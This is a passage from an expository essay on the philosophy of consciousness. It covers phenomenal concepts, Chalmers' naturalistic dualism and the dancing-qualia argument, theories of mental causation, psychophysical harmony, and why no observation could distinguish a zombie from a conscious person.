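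Some type-B physicalists, including Brian Loar and Katalin Balog, accept that the necessary link between brain and experience may be unlike any other. That would matter less if they could explain why experience should be the exception, and many of them look for the explanation in our concepts.

### Explaining the gap by how we think

A phenomenal concept is one we use to think of an experience in terms of what it is like. The phenomenal concept strategy, named by the philosopher Daniel Stoljar, is the view that something about these concepts would make us find an explanatory gap even if experience were entirely physical. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) calls this perhaps the most attractive option for a physicalist, because it would explain the gap in physical terms without denying experience.

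Loar proposed the best-known version in 1990. A hiker may learn to recognise a certain kind of cactus as "one of those" while knowing nothing about its botany. If she later reads a botanist's description of the species, she may not realise that it is the same plant. Loar thought that our concepts of experiences also work by recognition, so one of them could refer to a brain state even though we couldn't work this out by reasoning. But the hiker recognises the cactus by something else, such as the visual experience it gives her, whereas we recognise pain by pain itself. If we recognised the brain state by some further property, a dualist could say that this property is not physical.

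Chalmers objects to Loar's comparison between pain and the cactus. The hiker's concept and the botanist's can refer to the same plant because the hiker recognises it by its look. If, as Loar claims, we recognise pain without any such intermediary, the example gives us no reason to think that the concept of pain could refer to the same thing as a concept from neuroscience.

Papineau suggests that we form phenomenal concepts by thinking "the experience: —" and filling the blank with an experience that we are having or imagining, much as we put a word between quotation marks. This would explain why Mary cannot form the concept of seeing red while she is in her room, since she has nothing to put in the blank. Christopher Hill argues that we use different mental faculties to think about brains and about experiences, so we should expect to find a gap between them even if they are the same. Chalmers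 answers that we could explain any judgement about what is possible in psychological terms, such as that there could be red squares, without showing that it is wrong, so Hill needs to explain why our judgements about zombies in particular are unreliable.

In his dissertation *Epistemic Gaps and the Mind-Body Problem*, Foerster (2019) defends a simpler version, on which we cannot deduce truths such as "I am in pain" from physics because we cannot analyse phenomenal concepts in physical terms. He argues that Chalmers and others have no good reason to believe in this gap except that fact about our concepts. If so, they have already accepted an explanation of the gap that does not mention anything non-physical. The weak point is the assumption that deduction requires an analysis. Gettier's example suggests that it does not, and Foerster considers whether an approximate analysis might be enough.

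Stoljar objects that the strategy would also rescue theories that nearly everyone rejects. In 1963 Putnam argued against behaviourism by imagining people who feel pain but neither show it nor have any tendency to. If we can learn nothing about the world from a gap between concepts, behaviourists could dismiss this example too. Foerster accepts that they could, but says that Putnam was attacking only the claim that "pain" means a kind of behaviour. We have other reasons to reject the claim that pain is in fact behaviour, such as its conflict with our best psychological theories. Foerster's reply seems right, though accepting it means giving up an argument that many physicalists have found convincing.

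### A dilemma for every version

Chalmers argues that no version of the strategy can succeed. Let C be the feature of our concepts that is supposed to explain the gap. The physical facts have to explain C, and C has to explain our epistemic situation, by which he means which of our beliefs about experience are true and how well justified they are. He uses "explain" in a demanding sense, in which one thing explains another only if we cannot conceive of the first without the second. His argument is then:

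1. Either we can conceive of zombies that lack C, or we cannot.
2. If we can, the physical facts do not explain C.
3. If we cannot, then the zombies we conceive of have C but do not share our epistemic situation, so C does not explain it.
4. Therefore, either the physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

If C included having experiences, zombies would lack it by definition. Chalmers therefore lets physicalists describe C without mentioning experience, as a feature that a zombie's corresponding concepts could also have.

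The third step depends on the claim that zombies do not share our epistemic situation. Chalmers supports this with the example of Zombie Mary, who leaves her own black-and-white room and sees a tomato. She can then sort red things by sight and think "I am in this state now". But Mary also learns what it is like to see red, and Chalmers thinks Zombie Mary has nothing comparable to learn.

Papineau's version illustrates the dilemma. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can put one of its own internal states into the blank in "that state: —". Chalmers says we would expect the system to know that it is in this state, but not to know what the state is like in itself. If the engineer replaced the state with a different one that does the same job, we would have no reason to expect the system's knowledge to change. If we instead assume that the state is an experience, we can understand how the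 system might know what it is like, but then we have assumed what the physicalist needed to explain.

### Replies to the dilemma

Some physicalists accept that the physical facts do not explain C, the features of our phenomenal concepts that are supposed to explain the explanatory gap. They can say that this is just another explanatory gap, and that such gaps are compatible with physicalism. Chalmers considers this the most reasonable response for a type-B physicalist, but says that it assumes the compatibility the phenomenal concept strategy was meant to show, so the strategy no longer supports physicalism. Repeating the strategy for our concepts of phenomenal concepts would lead to a regress unless a physical explanation eventually ended it. Balog replied in 2012 that physicalists do have to assume what their opponents deny, but that their opponents have to do the same when they argue against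 the strategy. If she is right, neither side can use the strategy or Chalmers's dilemma to persuade the other. Foerster finds this response unpromising and looks for one that concedes less.

Others say that zombies do share our epistemic situation. According to Foerster, Papineau argued in 2007, as did Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, that a zombie's beliefs about what it calls "experience" are true, because they are about some other state that plays the same part in its life. Chalmers asks us to imagine two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in any sense beyond the functional one. The one who says no seems to be right. Chalmers allows that there might be creatures with a substitute for experience that they know just as well as we know ours, but these are not the zombies we conceive of, whose inner life is much poorer than ours.

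The most promising reply is that the dilemma requires C to explain too much. Esa Diaz-Leon made this reply in 2010, and Foerster develops it at greater length. He argues that even if zombies' beliefs about experience are all false, C has to explain only why nobody can infer our true beliefs about experience from physics, not why those beliefs are true. He compares C to a poison, which can explain why a man died despite being healthy without explaining why he was healthy. If zombies have C, they cannot deduce their beliefs about experience from physics either, and Chalmers finds this plausible.

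Chalmers argues that this is not enough, because the gap that matters is between physical knowledge and knowledge of experience. Mary's case is a problem for physicalism only because she learns something true. Foerster agrees that an explanation of the gap has to apply to people whose beliefs are true and count as knowledge, and says that his applies to Mary just as the poison applies to the healthy man.

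Foerster's reply seems to succeed against the dilemma as Chalmers states it. If a purely physical being with concepts like ours could not deduce truths about its experiences, our own inability to do so is poor evidence that experience is not physical. But the reply does not explain how a brain state could be what Mary comes to know when she sees red. To explain that, a type-B physicalist still has to rely on the claim that the experience is identical to the brain state, and needs separate reasons to believe it.

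### What type-B physicalists give up

Even if type-B physicalism is true, we cannot explain experience in the way we explain genes. A neuroscientist could explain why someone is in pain only by combining facts about his brain with a principle such as "pain is C-fibre firing", which she cannot derive from those facts. A dualist's explanation would have the same structure, but with a law instead of the identity. Chalmers and Jackson say the explanatory gap might then be "bridged, but it would not be closed".

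Levine had already accepted a similar view. He did not think the explanatory gap refuted physicalism, but in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* (1993) he calls the gap a "deep inadequacy" in physicalist theories.

Papineau thinks physicalists can explain just as much if they accept on ordinary evidence that pain is C-fibre firing as they could if they derived it from physics. Either way, a neuroscientist can explain why pain makes people pull away by showing how C-fibre firing does so. If pain turns out to be a more general state, she can also explain why C-fibre firing puts a person in that state, as long as she has found out from evidence what the state is.

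This is a good reply if we want to explain what pain does. But we could also use a derivation to learn about experiences that nobody has yet matched with a brain state. If type-B physicalism is true, the smell of ammonia is a physical process that Broad's archangel already knows about, but he still could not work out what ammonia smells like.

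## The view that experience is a basic feature of nature

Type-B physicalists cannot derive the link between C-fibres and pain from physics, so they add it to their theory as an identity. Chalmers also adds a link he cannot derive, but he calls it a law of nature and accepts that experience is then something beyond the physical. In 1995 he named this view naturalistic dualism. It is dualism because it adds a basic property to the ones that physicists recognise. He calls it naturalistic because, like a theory in physics, it has a few basic properties that obey simple laws, and it doesn't need souls.

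Chalmers models this view on nineteenth-century electromagnetism. Physicists could not explain electromagnetic phenomena by the mechanical processes they already knew, so Maxwell and others introduced charge and electromagnetic forces as basic, meaning that nothing simpler explained them. Their laws about these explained many other things, such as why a compass needle turns near an electric current. Chalmers hopes that psychophysical laws will similarly specify which physical systems have experiences, and of what kind.

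The comparison with charge is imperfect. Physicists needed charge to explain how bodies move, which is the kind of independent evidence Dennett asked for, whereas Chalmers' laws would leave the laws of physics unchanged.

DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, object instead that adding experience to the list of basic properties still gives a picture of the world from nobody's point of view. It is true for everyone that Christian List is looking at a beige computer screen, but they think this is not the same fact as the one he expresses by saying "I am seeing a beige computer screen". They suggest that reality may include facts that hold only from one person's perspective. Most philosophers would say that the two sentences express the same fact in different ways. Even if there are two facts, it is not obvious how the second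 would explain why some physical systems have a perspective and others do not.

### Structural coherence and the space of colours

Chalmers proposed three principles as a start on the theory. One of them, structural coherence, is that the structure of a person's experience matches the structure of her awareness, meaning the information directly available to her for controlling her behaviour.

Chalmers' main example is colour. The colours we experience vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so they form a three-dimensional space. The visual system also analyses light along three axes. Someone who knew only how the system processes light could therefore work out that colour experience has three dimensions. Chalmers thinks the same holds for the layout of the visual field and for the intensity of emotions, since a stronger emotion has a greater effect on later processing. We might also learn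 something about the structure of a bat's experience from research on how bats process echoes.

Neuroscientists already rely on something like this principle when they look for the brain processes that go with experience. If experience accompanies awareness, then Crick and Koch's synchronised firing and Baars' workspace are rival proposals about how the brain achieves awareness, and experiments can help decide between them. But like other work on the structure of experience, the principle rests on the assumption that experience exists.

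*Differential Functionalism* (2026) points out that a general claim of this kind is hard to test because it does not specify which physical structure should match experience. The paper proposes the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output of a system responds to a small change in each input. Under this proposal, a physical change that makes no difference to any output should make no difference to experience, and parts of a system that do not interact, even indirectly, should not share a single experience. The proposal would fail, for example, if someone still gave unified reports about both halves of the visual field after surgeons had interrupted every pathway between the two halves of the brain. The proposal is easier to refute than Chalmers' version, although researchers would still have to rely on what people report.

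### Organisational invariance and the dancing qualia

The principle of organisational invariance says that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same kind of experience. A description of this organisation lists a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and outside inputs. It must be detailed enough to determine everything the system can do, which for a brain probably means describing individual neurons. The principle implies that a person's experiences would stay the same if engineers replaced every neuron with a silicon chip that did the same job.

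Philosophers such as John Searle have thought that experience may require a particular biology. They ask whether anyone can believe that a system of water pipes feels pain. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, answers that it is just as hard to believe that a hundred billion neurons could produce experience, yet they do. To avoid relying on these competing intuitions, he imagines replacing the neurons gradually.

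Suppose that a silicon copy of Chalmers would have no experience, and that chips replace his neurons one by one while he watches a basketball game. His experience could vanish all at once when a single neuron is replaced, but no known basic law includes such a jump. Otherwise, his experience fades gradually. Halfway through the replacement, the resulting person, called Joe, exclaims at the bright red uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but experiences only a tepid pink and a slight twinge. Joe reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than the idea that the silicon copy is conscious.

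This argument does not exclude a silicon copy whose experiences are as vivid as ours but different. For that, he uses what he calls dancing qualia:

1. Suppose that a man and his silicon copy have the same organisation, but that when they look at an apple the man experiences red and the copy experiences blue.
2. Turn the man into the copy in ten stages by replacing a tenth of his brain with chips each time. The organisation stays the same throughout.
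3. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from one to the other. At some stage, then, replacing a tenth of the brain must make a noticeable difference to experience. To keep things simple, say that it turns red into blue.
4. Go back to just before that stage. Install the next silicon circuit beside the neurons it would replace, with a switch that determines which of the two interacts with the rest of the brain.
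5. Flip the switch. The man is now physically almost the same as he would be after the replacement, so the apple he experienced as red becomes blue. Flip it back and forth, and the two colours "dance" before his eyes.
6. His organisation has not changed, so he acts exactly as he would have done if nobody had touched the switch. He doesn't start, exclaim or form the thought that something has changed.
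7. It is not credible that a rational person's experience could change so much, while he was paying attention to it, without his being able to notice. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Searle imagined a patient who notices his experience disappearing but hears his own voice calmly reporting that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they always did, so nothing in his brain could correspond to his new panic.

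Chalmers admits that the argument has gaps. It does not rule out a shift too slight to notice, or one at the edge of the visual field, where the man is not paying attention. It also does not cover a copy that runs much faster than a brain, because the copy's circuits would not work in the man's head. But Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for experience to depend on the material only in these cases.

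Step 7 is more open to doubt. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) considers a case in which the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals from the back before and after the switch. He thinks it is not at all absurd that introspection would then miss a real change in experience. Chalmers answers that if this could happen, it might be happening to us all the time, since the molecules in our neurons constantly change while the neurons keep working in the same way. That would be disturbing, but perhaps not impossible. We trust ourselves to notice changes in experience because we have noticed many of them, but our processing also changed in all those cases, so they are weak evidence about a case in which it stays the same.

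Surgeons could in principle carry out the experiment, and Chalmers says the result would be hard to dispute seriously. But the man would say he saw the same red throughout whether or not his experience had changed, so his report could not settle the question. Philosophers are still working on these cases. *The Conscious Mind at 30*, a 2026 workshop in Bochum, had one poster on fading and dancing qualia and another on neural replacement.

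### Why this does not rule out zombies

Organisational invariance rules out zombies under the actual laws of nature, but the zombie argument requires only that they be possible under different laws. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with worlds in which two systems have the same organisation but only one is conscious. Chalmers compares this with relativity, since we can make sense of a world in which Einstein's theory is false without any reason to doubt it in ours.

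Even a proof that dancing qualia are contradictory would not make zombies impossible. It would show that if one system has an experience, every other system with the same organisation has it too. In a zombie world nobody has any experience that could fade or dance. The argument starts from the fact that some brains are conscious, which we know from our own case and not by reasoning alone.

Chalmers calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism because it holds that organisation is enough for experience in our world but is not the same thing as experience. Some physicalists could accept this too, so the argument does not support dualism.

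### The two aspects of information

Levine thought it odd that a brute fact should apply only to highly organised systems. Chalmers also thinks that "awareness" and "organisation" are too high-level to appear in a basic law, so he looks for something simpler that might explain both structural coherence and organisational invariance, and proposes information. A physical system carries information when it can be in different states and the differences between them affect what happens next. The metal strip in a thermostat can bend by many amounts, but it affects the boiler only by opening or closing a circuit, so with respect to the boiler it has only two states.

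Chalmers noticed that our colour experiences differ from one another in the same pattern as certain states of the visual system. He suggests that the experiences and the states are two aspects of the same information, one experiential and one physical. This would explain why experience and awareness have the same structure. It would also explain why experience depends on a system's organisation rather than its material, since a chip and a neuron can carry the same information.

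Chalmers called the idea "extremely speculative" and said it left important questions open, including whether all information has an experiential aspect. If it does, a mouse has simpler experiences than a human being, and a thermostat might have the simplest experience possible. Chalmers thinks this is less absurd than it sounds, because basic properties such as mass are everywhere. If only some information has an experiential aspect, the theory needs another law to determine which, and he did not offer one.

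### Three ways to fit experience among physical causes

Causal closure says that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If that is true, it is hard to see how a nonphysical pain could move a hand. In 2002 Chalmers described three main ways someone who rejects physicalism can respond.

**Interactionism** denies causal closure. Physical events cause experiences, and experiences cause physical events that physics alone would not have produced. An old objection is that nobody can explain how something non-physical would move matter. Chalmers answers that Newton could not explain how gravity pulls things either, and that basic laws never come with such an explanation. The more common objection is that interactionism conflicts with physics, but quantum mechanics may leave room for it. On some interpretations, a particle has no definite position until a conscious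 observer measures it, so consciousness causes the change, which physicists call collapse. DeBrota and List report that in 2022 Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen revived this idea, which most physicists had long dismissed. Physicists might one day be able to test some versions of it. But consciousness has no special role in other interpretations of quantum mechanics, and some have no collapse at all.

**Epiphenomenalism** accepts causal closure and denies that experiences have physical effects. This denial seems plainly false to most people. Chalmers replies that we observe only that pain regularly comes before the hand moves, and that we would observe the same if epiphenomenalism were true. The view also makes it puzzling how people's statements about their experiences could express knowledge of them. Chalmers finds no fatal flaw in the view, but he calls it inelegant because it gives experience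 so little to do with the rest of nature.

**Russellian monism** keeps causal closure while allowing experience to have physical effects. If the hidden nature of mass, which physics does not describe, is experiential, then experience produces the effects that physicists attribute to mass. One version is a form of panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature, and holds that there may be something it is like to be an electron. In another version, the hidden properties of particles are not experiences but make up experiences when they combine in the right way. Chalmers calls these protophenomenal properties.

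The main difficulty for Russellian monism is the combination problem, which William James raised against panpsychism in the nineteenth century. A person looking out of a window is a single subject who sees trees, sky and glass in one visual field. It is hard to see how the separate natures of countless particles could add up to that. Chalmers says we might expect "a disunified, jagged collection of phenomenal spikes" instead, and considers this easily the most serious problem for the view. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, thinks it is at least as intractable as the problem the view was meant to solve. Chalmers sees a difference between the two problems, because he believes he has an argument that structure and dynamics cannot add up to experience but knows of no such argument about protophenomenal properties. But we know nothing else about these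 properties, so it isn't surprising that nobody has found an argument against them.

### Where Chalmers' sympathies have lain

In 1995 Chalmers wrote that the physical laws seem to form a closed system, which left him close to epiphenomenalism. He mentioned the Russellian idea as a way for experience to have "a subtle kind of causal relevance", but advised scientists to ignore it. In *The Conscious Mind* he set interactionism aside, partly because it seemed to conflict with physics. By 2002 he considered that argument "much too glib". He gave some credence to all three views and found Russellian monism the most appealing, though he admitted his reasons were largely aesthetic.

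As far as his published remarks show, he has not settled on one of them since. Closer to Truth's *Chalmers's Panpsychism* traces his argument from the opposition between materialism and dualism, through panpsychism, towards Russellian monism. In his work with McQueen, he takes interactionism seriously. In an undated interview on Mind Matters, he distinguished the view that experience is a basic property from the view that it also belongs to a basic entity, the self, and spoke of dividing his credence.

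In a more recent interview with the broadcaster Chris Hayes, transcribed in *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (ry, 2026), Chalmers says that we still have no convincing materialist explanation of why brain processes feel like anything. He also finds it very unclear why silicon neurons should be any worse at producing consciousness than biological ones. He therefore still seems drawn to organisational invariance, which is compatible with all three views.

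### How anyone could test a psychophysical law

Love asks how such laws could be "stated, tested, or confirmed", and from whose perspective. He argues that any observer must be able to check a scientific claim, whereas an experience is available only to the person who has it. We cannot measure whether a power grid feels anything in the way a physicist measures a charge, and we cannot ask it.

Chalmers conceded that conclusive tests are impossible. He proposed that we start from our own experiences and other people's reports, and look for the simplest laws that fit them and agree with the rest of science. More than one set of laws may fit the evidence. Two theories could agree about every human being but disagree about thermostats, and we could then choose between them only on grounds such as simplicity.

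Physicalists have much the same difficulty. *From cacophony to hierarchy* argues that anyone who wants to find out which systems are conscious has to assume a regular, discoverable connection between a system's observable properties and its experience. Both physicalism and dualism with psychophysical laws supply such a connection. A neuroscientist who thinks that pain is a brain state must still find out which one, and like a dualist, she will ask people when they are in pain. She cannot determine from her results whether the connection is an identity or a law. Chalmers told Horgan that even if scientists one day agree on a theory of consciousness, philosophers will go on arguing about materialism and dualism, as they argue about what quantum mechanics means.

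### Why feelings fit behaviour

Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* raises a difficulty that would remain even if we could test the laws. If zombies make sense, then so do "pain-pleasure inverts", who behave just as we do but feel pleasure when we feel pain, and vice versa. Being stabbed gives an invert great pleasure, which makes it scream and run away, while eating gives it agony, which makes it take another bite. If the same behaviour could accompany opposite experiences, it is puzzling that our own experiences fit our behaviour so sensibly, a fit that philosophers call psychophysical harmony.

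Evolution does not explain this fit, though many people think it does because animals that enjoyed injuries would soon die out. Their argument assumes that pleasure makes animals seek more of whatever caused it. Among the inverts pleasure leads to avoidance, so they stay away from fires and survive as well as we do. *Psychophysical Harmony* similarly argues that natural selection can explain why damage puts animals in a brain state that leads to avoidance, but not why the laws pair that state with pain, since selection does not affect the laws. The paper describes a similar fit in perception. The brain state that makes you shape your hands to pick up a ball comes with an experience of something round, when the laws could have paired it with an experience of a triangle or random static.

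*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) disagrees. It accepts that swapping two colours might change nothing in a person's behaviour, but holds that someone who had pleasure in place of pain would make choices that ruled out long-term survival. It concludes that explaining the function of feeling would also explain experience. Chalmers had said that, for any function, we cannot know in advance that explaining it would explain experience. But the inverts, whose pleasure and pain are swapped, would make the same choices as we do, so the objection works only if being pursued is part of what pleasure is. The paper concedes that its example shows only that if such a state is conscious, there are limits on how it can feel.

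The match between feelings and behaviour is especially hard for epiphenomenalists to explain. William James argued that if feelings had no effects, it would be an extraordinary accident that they seem so well suited to encouraging useful behaviour. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) endorses his argument and takes it as a reason to look for new physical laws in which consciousness plays a part. Chalmers agrees that epiphenomenalism makes the match between experiences and reports look like a lucky coincidence. He suggests that an epiphenomenalist might show that the laws we have are the most natural ones, but nobody has yet done so. Interactionists face the puzzle too, because the inverts' pleasure also has effects. They have to explain why pain causes avoidance rather than pursuit.

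One could reply that pain is bad only because of what it makes us do, so the fit is unsurprising. If pain made us seek it out, it would be good. *Psychophysical Harmony* responds with the example of a mind that has no body but has exactly the experience of someone being tortured. This experience causes no behaviour but still seems terrible. The example is persuasive if such a mind is conceivable, which a type-A physicalist would deny.

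The paper concludes that harmony is evidence for God, because God would have a reason to choose laws under which feelings make sense. The Scientific American article treats this as an overreaction and proposes laws of nature that work towards a goal, such as bringing experience and behaviour into line. Both proposals assume that the actual laws were unlikely, but no one knows how to assign probabilities to the laws that might have held instead. The article also mentions a simpler option, which is to conclude that Dennett was right and that feeling and behaviour were never separate. Chalmers cannot do this without giving up the hard problem. The dancing-qualia argument does not help him either, because it assumes that experience and judgement fit together.

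## Why no observation could tell a zombie from a conscious person

Suppose a neurologist examines Chalmers and his zombie twin. She shines a light into their eyes, scans their brains and asks them what chocolate tastes like. Each test ends in a physical result, such as a narrower pupil, a pattern on a screen or a spoken sentence. Since the twin is physically identical to Chalmers, both men produce the same results. A better scanner would not help, because it too could detect only physical differences, and the two brains have none.

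The definition of a zombie therefore implies that no instrument could detect one. This is one case of Chalmers' general claim that we learn about things outside us only through their structure and function.

If some events in the brain are random, as quantum theory suggests, even two conscious duplicates might soon give different answers. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, deals with this by imagining a zombie universe with the same random events as ours. The neurologist still can't tell which man is conscious if each result is as likely for one man as for the other.

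Moody (1994), in *Conversations with Zombies*, argued that consciousness does affect behaviour, but that we should look for its effects in whole communities that share a language. His zombies match a functional description of human cognition, while Chalmers requires a complete physical duplicate. A zombie world in Chalmers' sense therefore contains every book in ours, letter for letter, including Moody's paper. If a community of unconscious beings had no words for experience, its books and conversations would differ from ours, so it would not be a physical duplicate of our community.

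### What the tests do to the odds

Suppose the neurologist is 99.9 per cent sure that the man in her clinic is conscious, and gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to his being a zombie. Her odds are 999 to 1 that he is conscious. Bayes' theorem tells her how a test result should change them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if he is conscious ÷ probability of the result if he is a zombie)

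The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a conscious man of his kind would cry out at a pinprick 95 per cent of the time. His zombie twin would do so just as often, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, and the odds stay at 999 to 1. If she runs a thousand more tests, the odds will still be 999 to 1, because each test multiplies them by 1.

A zombie and a conscious person would produce the same observations, whereas ordinary evidence is more likely under one hypothesis than another. If each test result were twice as likely from a conscious person as from a zombie, ten independent tests would multiply the odds that the subject is conscious by 1,024. Starting odds of a thousand to one would rise to about a million to one.

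The calculation shows that her confidence that the man is conscious must come from something other than the tests, but it gives her no reason to doubt that he is. She knows that she has experiences and that her brain is much like his, and she may expect the laws of nature to work the same way for similar brains. She can still use the tests to rule out that he is a robot with rubber skin, since a robot's scan would look different. But a person and his zombie twin both have human brains, so finding a human brain does not favour either hypothesis.

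### Three claims about zombies

Zombies would be undetectable, but Chalmers does not suspect that there are any among us. The table separates that suspicion from two other claims.

| Claim | What could count for or against it | Chalmers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are zombies. | Each person's own experience, and the expectation that similar brains obey the same laws | There is little reason to believe it. |
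| Zombies could arise under the actual laws of nature. | A theory of how those laws connect brains with experience | They probably could not. |
| A zombie world is metaphysically possible. | Arguments about whether the idea is contradictory and whether conceivable things are possible | It is possible. |

Anyone who claims that some people are zombies needs a reason to think that the laws have exceptions. Under one such law, only people born on a Tuesday would have experiences. Someone born on a Monday could refute this law from her own case, but someone born on a Tuesday could not, and no test on other people would help her. She could still reject it because it is more complicated than a law without the exception and explains nothing extra. Not everyone finds this reasoning sufficient. Robert Kirk's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers who think they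 can prove that other people have minds may reject zombies for that reason alone. Keith Campbell, who invented the "imitation man", thought instead that we really are ignorant of other minds.

Whether zombies could arise under the actual laws of nature depends on what those laws tie experience to. If they tie it to how a system is organised, as Chalmers argued with his dancing qualia thought experiment, then every atom-by-atom copy of a conscious person is conscious. If they tie it to something that copying the atoms would leave out, such as a soul, then a copy might be a zombie.

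Neither question settles whether a zombie world is metaphysically possible. To show that it is impossible, a critic has to find a contradiction in it, as Kirk and Cottrell tried to do, or attack the step from what we can conceive to what is possible.

One such attack uses "anti-zombies", physical duplicates of us that are conscious because of the physical facts alone. These seem conceivable too, but zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. They have the same physical properties, so if those properties are enough to make an anti-zombie conscious, they would make a zombie conscious too. In his entry, Kirk credits Frankish and others with the argument and suggests we might conclude that conceivability is no guide to possibility. He thinks Chalmers' most promising reply is to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable. That denial needs support from elsewhere, such as the claim that truths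 about experience never follow from truths about structure and dynamics. The reply gives people who doubt that claim no reason to prefer zombies to anti-zombies.

Chalmers' argument requires only that zombies be metaphysically possible, because physicalism is the view that the physical facts determine all the facts. A proof that none of us is a zombie would not affect the argument.

### Why zombies share every physical fact with us

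Chalmers makes his zombie twin physically identical to himself so that the comparison is fair, not to protect zombies from experiments. He wants to know whether the physical facts entail experience. If the twin lacked a single neuron, a physicalist could say that the missing neuron explained the missing experience. Since the twin has every physical property Chalmers has, the only remaining question is whether experience must come with them.

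The same method works for simpler questions. To find out whether the moves in a chess game determine who wins, we can imagine two games with exactly the same moves and ask whether one could end in checkmate and the other not. This is impossible, so the moves determine the result. But one game could be played with wooden pieces and the other with ivory ones, so the moves don't determine what the pieces are made of. Someone who had only the list of moves could never find out the material, because we kept the moves the same in both games.

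Unlike a zombie and its conscious twin, an unresponsive patient and a healthy person differ physically, so doctors can ask whether the differences matter. Suppose a woman with a brain injury lies with her eyes open but does not react when anyone speaks to her. A scan finds a pattern of activity that appears in 80 per cent of conscious patients with such injuries and 10 per cent of unconscious ones. The likelihood ratio is 8, so if her doctor started with even odds, the odds that she is conscious become 8 to 1. The percentages depend on a bridging principle, an assumption about which signs indicate experience. If the doctor accepts that assumption, the scan is evidence that she is conscious. But no scan could distinguish her from her zombie twin, who would have the same injuries and brain activity.

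### The objection that an undetectable difference is no difference

Verificationists held that a statement is meaningful only if someone could verify that it is true or false. On their view, "This man is a zombie" doesn't describe any possibility, because no observation could show whether it is true. Some philosophers draw a similar conclusion from Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. They hold that a word has a meaning only if other people can check whether we are using it correctly, and nobody else can check a word for something that only one person could know about.

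Dennett reaches much the same conclusion without a theory of meaning. According to Chalmers, Dennett has described the foundation of his philosophy as "third-person absolutism". His data are whatever an outside observer could record, including everything people say about their own experiences, and he thinks a theory that explains all of this leaves nothing out. In his view, there is no difference between the two men for the neurologist to miss. In his paper on the preposterousness of zombies, he asks their defenders to show him why the hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously.

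Chalmers replies that each of us has evidence in our own case. If you stub your toe, you do not need to watch yourself hopping to find out that it hurts. Chalmers accepts that a full explanation of what people say about consciousness might remove an outside observer's grounds for believing in anything further. It would not remove the grounds that each person has from being conscious. This is where the diamonds differ from the twins. Nobody is in a position to notice the jeweller's alleged difference, whereas Chalmers has the experience that his twin lacks. (The twin would say that he has it too, and whether that weakens Chalmers' evidence is a separate question.)

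Verificationism also has trouble with some ordinary facts. Perhaps a particular dinosaur sneezed on the day it died and left no trace of the sneeze. A verificationist can answer that a bystander could have heard it. She cannot say this about a zombie, since no bystander would notice anything unusual. But she has to explain why only a bystander's evidence should count. Kirk argues in his entry that using verificationism here begs the question, because our ability to think and talk about our own experiences is one of the things that make the theory doubtful.

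That refutes the theory of meaning more easily than it refutes Dennett. He can treat your conviction that your toe hurts as something your brain does, which an observer could record along with the hopping. He and Chalmers disagree about whether evidence has to be something other people could share. Scientists have good reason to insist on this when they study diamonds, but Kent points out that we get all our evidence for physical theories through consciousness. A physicist has to see a dial to read it, and if seeing involves more than processing, then some of her evidence was never fully public. Dennett would deny that it does, so the dispute again depends on whether there is anything to explain beyond the functions.

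### Could physics find an effect of experience?

The neurologist's tests cannot tell the two men apart because the men are physically identical for as long as she examines them. Suppose experience affects what brains do, as interactionists believe, and an engineer makes a copy of Chalmers that matches him atom for atom at noon but has no experience. Unless something else affects the copy's brain in the way experience affects Chalmers's, the two brains will soon behave differently, and a physicist could in principle measure the difference. The copy would then no longer be a physical duplicate, so it would not be a zombie. But the physicist would have discovered something about conscious beings that known physics does not predict.

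Nobody has found such an effect. Kent observes that current physics describes living creatures very well, so any effect must be subtle, but he still thinks physicists should look for one. For many events, quantum theory predicts only probabilities, which physicists calculate using the Born rule. In *Quanta and Qualia*, Kent (2016) suggests that experience might slightly alter these probabilities. He starts from James' argument that feelings must have effects because they suit our survival so well. If the laws of physics slightly favoured outcomes that contain more experience, creatures with richer experiences might have had an advantage in evolution.

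Kent illustrates the idea with a formula:

true probability = C × quantum probability × A

A is a weight that depends on the experiences an outcome contains, and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. His formula applies to the whole history of the universe, but a simpler case shows how it works. Suppose quantum theory gives two outcomes a 50 per cent chance each. One contains more experience and has a weight of 1.01, and the other has a weight of 1. The formula then makes their probabilities about 50.25 and 49.75 per cent. A physicist would need about a million trials to detect this shift with the confidence particle physicists require to claim a discovery.

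Kent calls his model a cartoon and does not take its details seriously. He also admits that it leaves part of James' puzzle unsolved, because equations of this kind might work just as well if we swapped the labels "pain" and "pleasure".

*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) argues that experience must have physical effects, because people talk and write about their experiences, and so information about experience must somehow get into the physical world. The paper also concludes that this points to a defect in the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum measurement outcomes. An epiphenomenalist would answer that brain processes produce the talk and that psychophysical laws make it match the experiences. Even if the epiphenomenalist is wrong and experience does have physical effects, it doesn't follow that the Born rule is defective, because experience could affect matter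 without changing those probabilities.

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there, but anyone who measures it finds it in only one of them. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen (2021) develop the old proposal that consciousness makes a superposition collapse into one of its states. In their main model, experience determines when an outcome happens, and the Born rule still gives the probability of each one. They explore this idea without endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, in which nothing collapses.

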